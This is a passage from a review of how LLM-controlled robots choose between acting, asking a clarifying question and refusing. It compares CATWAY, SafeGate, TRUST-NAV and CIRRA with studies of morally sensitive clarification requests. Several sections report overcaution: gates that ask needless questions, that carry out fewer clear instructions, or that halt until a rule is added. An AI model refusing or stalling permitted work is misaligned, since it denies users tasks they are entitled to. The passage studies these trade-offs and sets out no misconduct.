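1. A language model lists what the user might want and rates how well each possibility fits the conversation so far.
2. The model proposes several actions and estimates how well each would serve each possible intention.
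3. It also proposes several questions. For each, it simulates the user's reply, updates the list of intentions and estimates how well the best action would then do.
4. REVOIR subtracts the costs of asking and answering. It asks the best question if that has a higher value than acting now, and otherwise acts.

This differs from asking the question that would reduce uncertainty the most. The robot may not know who will eat the soup, but the answer is no use if the robot would choose the same bowl for everyone.

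On ADAPT, a benchmark of household tasks in which users have their own preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a version that always asked. A language model played the users, though, so the results don't show how patient real people would be.

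In another test, users could correct the system after it answered an ambiguous factual question. REVOIR often assigned no benefit to asking first, because a correction would supply the same information. Relying on later correction makes sense for a robot that might pour soup into the wrong bowl, but not for one that might start a fire. REVOIR doesn't treat refusal as a separate choice, so it can't determine whether to ask or refuse.

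### Testing the prices

The loss matrix is only useful if the four probabilities are reasonable. CATWAY prompts a language model ten times to choose which of the four labels fits an instruction, and once more to score the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression turns these eleven answers into probabilities. Derner fitted it on 432 labelled household instructions and then left it unchanged.

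The extra scores matter because the ten answers usually agree. Depending on the model, all ten were the same for 74% to 98% of the instructions used for fitting. If all ten are "clear", the action a vote-only gate chooses depends on how much probability it leaves for the other three labels. Leaving 3.6% for each is enough to make it ask, mainly because unsafe actions are penalized heavily. Two of the six vote-only gates left too much and never carried out a clear instruction in any of the tests.

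Derner tested CATWAY with three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. There were 441 household instructions, 181 for a factory robot and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a benchmark by another team. The table shows the average loss per instruction over the six configurations:

| | Model calls | Household | Two new domains | TRUST-NAV |
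|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal rule | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

The direct prompt asks the model whether to execute, ask or refuse. CATWAY's household loss was about a third of the direct prompt's. But CATWAY had an advantage in this comparison, because it learned from labelled examples and was designed to minimize the same losses that Derner used to score it.

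The conformal rule forms a prediction set from the ten answers. It acts if the set contains only "clear", refuses if it contains only "infeasible", "unsafe" or both, and otherwise asks. Outside the household tests, it did about as well as CATWAY, with no statistically significant difference for any configuration. The prompt that states the costs, which uses a single model call, was also competitive there for four of the six configurations. CATWAY's extra computation therefore helped mainly on instructions like those it had learned from.

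CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration. Although its costs favour asking, it refused without asking in 849 of 852 cases, because the models were usually confident that these instructions were unsafe. The conformal rule also carried out none, while models given the prompt that states the costs carried out five. For a single configuration, zero failures in 142 instructions is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

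CATWAY carried out 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the direct prompt. With these penalties for error, that is a good trade, but users who get a question in response to a clear request may disagree. In the new domains the gap was smaller, at 93% against 98%.

Derner's work is a single-author preprint. All the tests used text, and no robot carried out a plan, even in simulation. The costs are Derner's stated preferences, not measurements of harm or the views of robot operators. After seeing test results, Derner also drew up the list of 120 versions from which CATWAY was selected and the rule for selecting it. The selection itself used only the household examples set aside for fitting, but the test is still less independent than it looks.

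### SafeGate's fixed rules

Two other recent systems choose between acting, asking and refusing without a loss matrix. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, present SafeGate, which uses a language model to list the hazards of a command and any important facts that are missing. It then tries to match each hazard to a template of safety conditions, written by people, and goes through these rules in order until one applies:

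1. If there is a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at a person, refuse.
2. If there is a severe hazard and it is unclear whether the robot can prevent it, ask.
3. If a hazard has no matching template, stop until someone adds one.
4. If critical information is missing, ask.
5. If the model is unsure whether it has correctly identified a critical hazard, ask.
6. Otherwise, go ahead under the safety conditions.

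SafeGate refuses some requests at once and asks about others, which seems sensible. It also distinguishes between mild and severe hazards, whereas CATWAY gives every unsafe action the same penalty of 20.

The order of the rules can cause problems, though. If the model tentatively identifies a severe hazard that can't be prevented, both the first and fifth rules apply. The first takes precedence, so SafeGate refuses without asking.

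In a test on 230 tasks with GPT-4o, SafeGate authorized 92.8% of the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones. It asked for more information on only 28.3% of the ambiguous tasks, although the benchmark treated asking as the correct response to those. Obi and colleagues say that SafeGate authorized the ambiguous tasks it could resolve by reasoning, but that its use of questions needs more work. GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt asked questions on 91.3% of the ambiguous tasks, but also on 48.2% of the safe ones. Which system is better depends on how bad it is to ask a needless question, which SafeGate's rules don't include.

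### TRUST-NAV's fixed thresholds

*Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) introduced a gate and the TRUST-NAV benchmark, which has 206 instructions for a robot in a simulated flat. Of these, 95 are ordinary, 41 are ambiguous ("Go to the chair"), 40 name something that isn't there ("Go to the piano") and 30 contradict the map, such as by mentioning a fridge in a bedroom. None is unsafe, so the benchmark can't be used to measure whether a gate prevents accidents.

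The gate uses a language model to score each instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity (*A*), missing objects (*M*) and contradictions with the map (*C*). It refuses if M is above 0.80 or C is above 0.85. Otherwise, it asks if A is above 0.40. If none of these limits applies, it calculates

R = 0.3A + 0.4M + 0.3C,

and acts if R is at most 0.30, asks if it is at most 0.70, and refuses if it is higher.

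The separate limits catch a serious problem that the average would hide. If a missing piano has an M of 0.9 and there is no other problem, R is only 0.36, which on its own would lead the robot to ask a question. Sobczak and colleagues want the robot to refuse at once, because the piano isn't on the map. But a person who asked for the piano may have meant the keyboard, so they take a side in the dispute without estimating how much harm either mistake would do.

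The published limits also make the last rule useless. An instruction that gets past them has an A of at most 0.40, an M of at most 0.80 and a C of at most 0.85. Its R is therefore at most 0.695, which is below the threshold of 0.70.

With GPT-5.4-mini, the gate chose the right response to 88% of the ambiguous instructions and 97% of the contradictory ones, compared with 78% and 87% for a simple planner based on the same model. However, it correctly went ahead with 72% of the ordinary multi-step instructions, compared with 93% for the simple planner. Overall, the gate scored 84% and the planner 85%. The overall score treats a needless question and a trip to the wrong room as equally bad, so it doesn't show which system would be better in everyday use.

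Hand-set thresholds are also easy to change without noticing the effect. Derner found that the released code contains two sets of values, the defaults and those in the experiment code, and that neither matches the paper. Given an instruction with an ambiguity score of 0.5 and no other problem, the gate would ask with the paper's values or the experiment code's, but act with the defaults. In Derner's two new domains, the defaults produced average losses of 0.624 to 1.182, depending on the model, while the experiment code's values produced 0.083 to 0.271.

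### What if the prices change?

With a loss matrix, changing a price has a visible effect. Here are the two earlier cases again, with the same probabilities but different prices. The three numbers are the expected losses of acting, asking and refusing:

| Prices | Probably clear (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) | Probably infeasible or unsafe (0.05, 0.20, 0.50, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.45, 0.85, 3.00: ask | 7.50, 1.05, 0.80: refuse |
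| Questions cost half as much | 2.45, 0.43, 3.00: ask | 7.50, 0.53, 0.80: ask |
| Questions cost three times as much | 2.45, 2.55, 3.00: act | 7.50, 3.15, 0.80: refuse |
| Wrong refusals cost more | 2.45, 0.78, 5.80: ask | 7.50, 0.80, 1.40: ask |

The last row uses one of Derner's alternative cost matrices. In this matrix, refusing costs 8 for a clear instruction and 5 for an ambiguous one, and asking about an infeasible instruction costs only 0.5.

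When the penalty for asking is high, the robot acts in the first case despite a 5% chance that the instruction is unsafe. An operator who raised the penalty because workers had complained about interruptions might not expect that. It would be wise to test any new penalties on a few such cases before using them on a robot.

If the cost of an unsafe action rises from 20 to 100 and everything else stays the same, the robot acts less often and asks more often, but it doesn't refuse any sooner, because the refusal rule, 4i + 5u > 3, doesn't include that cost. Yet the cost of asking about an unsafe instruction is supposed to include the chance that the robot gives in. If that chance is still 1 in 20, the cost of asking should rise from 2 to 6, and the robot should refuse an instruction that is either clear or unsafe when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 33%, instead of 60%. Derner's tests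 varied the cost of unsafe actions but kept the cost of asking at 2, so they probably underestimate how soon a robot should refuse when an accident would be very serious.

The matrix also has no row for looking around first. If the robot thinks a request is infeasible only because it hasn't opened the cupboard, opening it may carry the lowest penalty. A designer could add a row for this, with a penalty that depends on how far away the cupboard is.

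## How can a clarifying question go wrong?

In KnowNo's microwave example, the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" Using the metal bowl would break a safety rule. If the person says "metal", the robot has to refuse something it has just offered to do. Someone who doesn't know that metal is dangerous in a microwave might also take the question to mean that either bowl is safe, and later microwave the metal one themselves.

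### What a question implies

Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams argue in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2022) that when a robot asks which of several forbidden acts a person meant, it implies that it is willing to do one of them. For example, a person tells a robot to punch "the student", and the robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. When the person says Alice, the robot refuses because punching her is forbidden, but it still hasn't ruled out punching Bob.

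Their explanation uses two of Grice's maxims, that speakers should ask only for relevant information and for no more than the conversation needs. If the robot won't punch anyone, it doesn't need to know which student the person meant, so its question breaks both maxims. But listeners usually assume that speakers follow the maxims, so they conclude that the answer matters and that the robot would punch at least one of the students.

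Robots ask such questions because their software typically asks for clarification as soon as a phrase fits several objects, and waits for the person's answer before checking whether the action is allowed. As a result, a robot with good safety rules can sound as if it has none.

"Plastic or metal?" is a milder case, because the robot would microwave one of the bowls. The question is misleading only because it presents both as acceptable.

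### Do people draw that conclusion?

Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, asked 47 people online to imagine a robot in front of two important laboratory computers and to answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants then imagined telling the robot to "destroy the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the right, and answered the same questions again.

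| Average rating | Before the robot's question | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying a computer would be permissible | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| The robot would think it permissible | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| The robot would obey the order | 4.1 | 5.2 |

All three ratings rose, although the participants' own view of destroying a computer stayed just below the middle of the scale. The experiment had no control group, so answering the questions twice might alone have raised the ratings. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, repeated the experiment with 60 people, 29 of whom read "inspect" instead of "destroy". The ratings rose more among those who read "destroy".

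In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019), 58 people watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory where a computer was running someone's experiment. Half saw a person ask Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other half saw the person ask Pepper to knock it over. In both videos, Pepper asked whether the person meant the computer on the left or the one on the right. Before and after watching, the participants rated whether it would be permissible for Pepper to knock over a computer, and whether Pepper would think so.

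Both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the request to knock the computer over. This effect is large by the usual standards but imprecise, because each group had only 29 people. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

People who only watched someone else talk to the robot changed their ratings about as much as people who imagined giving the order themselves, so a badly worded question might also mislead others in the room.

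In both controlled experiments, the control group never saw a harmful request. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request itself could therefore have raised the ratings, whatever the robot said in reply. The experiments also measured only what people said in a survey, not what they would do.

### Checking each reading before speaking

Jackson and Williams's remedy is to check what is permitted before asking. When a phrase could refer to several things, their program simulates each reading in a temporary copy of the robot's knowledge of the world. It looks for a way to carry out the request that breaks no rule and that the robot is able to do. The robot's reply depends on how many readings pass:

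- If none pass, the robot explains what is wrong with each and waits.
- If one passes, the robot says that it is assuming this reading and starts work.
- If several pass, the robot asks which of them the person meant.

Suppose a person says "get the vase" when there is a plastic vase and a fragile one that the robot isn't allowed to handle. The robot says it assumes the person wants the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the fragile one, and goes to get the plastic one. If the person says "destroy the notebook" and there are two, the robot explains that it can't destroy either. With the two bowls, it would say it assumes the person means the plastic one.

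Jackson and Williams considered having the robot wait for the person to confirm the assumption, but decided against it because waiting would slow down people acting in good faith, who probably meant the permitted reading anyway. They suggest waiting if a wrong assumption could have very serious consequences. The assumption could be wrong if, for instance, the person meant a third vase that the robot can't see. In the preprint of *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) also mention a case the program doesn't yet handle. If dozens of readings are forbidden and only one is permitted, it makes less sense to assume that the person meant the permitted one.

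To test the remedy, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people a video in which someone alone in an office asks Pepper to steal "the cash box". In one version, Pepper asks whether to steal the green one or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated Pepper as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate. They were also less likely to think the theft would be permissible, or that Pepper would think it was permissible.

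Both groups heard the same request, so the request can't explain the difference. This removes the main weakness of the earlier experiments. But the evidence for a difference is much stronger in what people thought of the robot than in their own moral views. Jackson and Williams report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit the predicted difference than no difference. The factor was about 12,900 for whether participants thought Pepper would find the theft permissible, but only 19 for whether they found it permissible themselves.

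The test also can't show whether the question made theft seem more acceptable or the refusal made it seem less acceptable. The first video ended before the person could choose a cash box and hear Pepper refuse. Jackson and Williams expect a later refusal might reduce the difference but wouldn't eliminate it.

### Does leaving out an option hide the conflict?

*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) also limits the options in a question. The system is for household robots that receive new instructions while still busy with earlier ones. A language model checks whether each action in a new instruction matches exactly one of the robot's skills, and whether it is clear where the action should take place. If either check fails, CIRRA asks a question and offers a few possible answers, limited to those that fit the robot's skills, the known places and the current situation.

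Filtering out tasks a robot can't perform keeps it from offering to do laundry when it can't. But suppose a designer also filtered out options that safety rules forbid. If a metal bowl, a plastic bowl and a glass bowl were on the counter and a rule forbade using the metal one, the robot would ask, "Plastic or glass?" A person who had meant the metal bowl might pick one of the other two and never learn that a rule had blocked the original request.

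Not mentioning the metal bowl would often do no harm, because most people who want hot soup don't care about the bowl. But the person could go on believing that the metal bowl is safe. The rule or the robot's information could also be wrong, and the person is unlikely to correct the mistake if the robot never mentions the bowl.

Jackson and Williams's program has the same gap. If only one reading of the instruction is permitted, the robot explains why it ruled out the others. If two or more are permitted, it asks about those and doesn't mention the rest. A better question would also name the excluded option and the reason for excluding it: "Plastic or glass? The metal one can't go in the microwave." To keep questions short, the robot could do this only for options the person might well have meant.

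The tests of CIRRA don't show how much this matters. Zhang and colleagues wrote 120 household episodes, 21 of which called for a clarifying question. CIRRA chose the right type of response in 74% of all episodes, compared with 59% for a language model that chose directly. The score depends on whether the system asks when it should, not on whether it offers the right options. Their 125 trials with a physical robot covered interrupting, queueing and combining tasks, but not asking clarifying questions.

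### Questions that get a poor answer

A *leading question* pushes the person towards one answer. "You mean the plastic bowl, right?" is easy to agree with, especially if the person assumes the robot has a good reason for suggesting it. Suppose 52 of 100 people meant the plastic bowl and 48 the metal one, as KnowNo's scores roughly imply for people who don't know the rule. If all 52 say yes, and so do half of the 48, then 24 of the 76 yeses come from people who meant the metal bowl. A robot that saved these answers as calibration examples would learn from 24 wrong labels.

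A *vague question* has the opposite problem, because it doesn't tell the person what information is missing. In Derner's tests, every gate that asked a question used the same one: "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?" For ambiguous instructions, the scripted person then supplied the missing detail. A real person may not know which detail is missing and could just repeat "heat the soup in the bowl."

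Jackson and Williams point out that people have usually already phrased a request in a way they expect the robot to understand. For a request such as "Take the thing to the place", which could have hundreds of readings, they suggest that the robot either name the words it didn't understand or mention two or three likely readings and add "or did you mean something else?" It should check that those readings are permitted before mentioning them. Yeke and colleagues include a similarly specific example reply in their prompts. When asked for a warm cup, the robot says that it can't tell from the image which cup is warm.

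Sometimes the person doesn't know the answer. A guest may not know what is in the cupboards, and even the owner may not know whether a bowl is microwave-safe. If the robot asks "Is this bowl microwave-safe?", a person who is hungry and unsure may well say yes. The robot should instead ask about something the person can check, such as whether there is a microwave symbol on the bottom. It should also make it easy to say "I don't know", because that answer is more useful than a guess.

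Finally, people who are asked too many questions may stop paying attention to them. If 19 of every 20 questions are needless, someone who says "yes" every time without listening will be right 19 times, but the other question may be an important one, like the one about the metal bowl. Many interviewees in *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), a study of how people would like to work with several robots, preferred to assign tasks themselves, partly to avoid unnecessary conversations. Several others wanted a robot to handle familiar tasks alone but ask about new or complicated ones.

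Derner suggests monitoring how often people confirm their instructions unchanged, though nobody has yet tested this as a warning sign. A high rate could mean the questions are unnecessary, or that people have stopped listening. A designer could find out which by including some test questions where "yes" is the wrong answer.

### When the reply only insists

Even a good question can get an uninformative reply, like the one Derner's scripted person gave about unsafe instructions: "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." The person sounds certain but hasn't said which bowl they meant, what it is made of or why the rule shouldn't apply. A robot can check whether a reply rules out any of the readings or world states that were still possible. If it doesn't, the robot has no reason to change its conclusion.

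| Reply | What the robot learns | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| "The plastic one." | What the person meant | Go ahead |
| "It's ceramic. It only looks like metal." | A possible fact about the bowl | Check the bowl if it can |
| "That rule is only for when the microwave is on." | A possible exception to the rule | Check with whoever set the rule |
| "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." | Nothing about the bowl or the rule | Keep to its earlier decision |
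| "I know it's metal. Do it anyway." | That the person meant the forbidden option | Refuse and explain |

The meaning of a reply also depends on the question. "Exactly as I said" adds nothing after "Could you clarify?", but after "Did you mean the metal bowl?" it confirms that the person did, so the conflict is genuine. The reply doesn't give the robot permission to break the rule in either case.

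### Refusing without giving up

*Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), cited by Derner, reports a preference for a robot that tries something over one that refuses. In the cash box test, however, people thought it more appropriate for Pepper to refuse than to ask. These findings seem to conflict, but a robot asked to steal has nothing acceptable to try, whereas one asked to heat soup can often use another bowl. The preference is a good reason to look for a permitted alternative, but not to relax a safety rule.

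A robot can also refuse and suggest something else in the same reply. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of how robots should respond to unsafe commands, calls this a constructive refusal. Jackson and Williams cite earlier work in which people liked a robot less when the politeness of its refusal didn't match the seriousness of the request. A robot should therefore avoid lecturing someone over a minor mistake, such as picking the wrong bowl.

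### Three questions about a bowl

The following wordings apply these points to the request to heat the soup. They are suggestions, and nobody has tested them on users.

If a plastic and a metal bowl are on the counter and the robot doesn't know which one the person means, it could ask:

> "Which bowl did you mean? I can use the plastic one, but the metal one can't go in the microwave."

The first sentence doesn't favour either bowl, and a person can't answer it with an automatic "yes". The second makes clear that the robot won't microwave the metal bowl, while allowing that the person may have meant it. If the person answers "the metal one", they already know why the robot can't use it.

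If any bowl will do, but the only one in view is metal and the cupboards are shut, the robot doesn't know whether the task is possible. Usually it should just look. If there are many cupboards and the person is nearby, it could ask:

> "The only bowl I can see is metal, which can't go in the microwave. Do you know where there's a plastic or ceramic one? If not, I'll look."

By saying "the only bowl I can see", the robot tells the person that it hasn't searched everywhere. The question is about where the bowls are, so the answer can't count as permission to use the metal one. The last sentence lets the person say "no" without ending the task or having to guess.

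If the robot has searched the cupboards and found only metal bowls, there is probably a genuine conflict. It could then say:

> "I can't heat the soup, because all the bowls I've found are metal and metal can't go in the microwave. Is there another dish I could use, or would you like the soup cold?"

This wording starts with the refusal, so the question can't suggest that the robot might microwave a metal bowl. "All the bowls I've found" leaves room for the person to mention one the robot missed.

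The reason also has to be general enough to be useful. Jackson and Williams compare three ways for a robot to refuse to knock over a computer. They find "I cannot damage laboratory equipment" more natural than a refusal about only the two computers involved or one about damage of any kind. In the kitchen, "I can't use this bowl" might lead the person to offer another metal one, and "I can't heat soup" would be false. If the robot says "Metal can't go in the microwave", the person knows to look for a dish that isn't metal.
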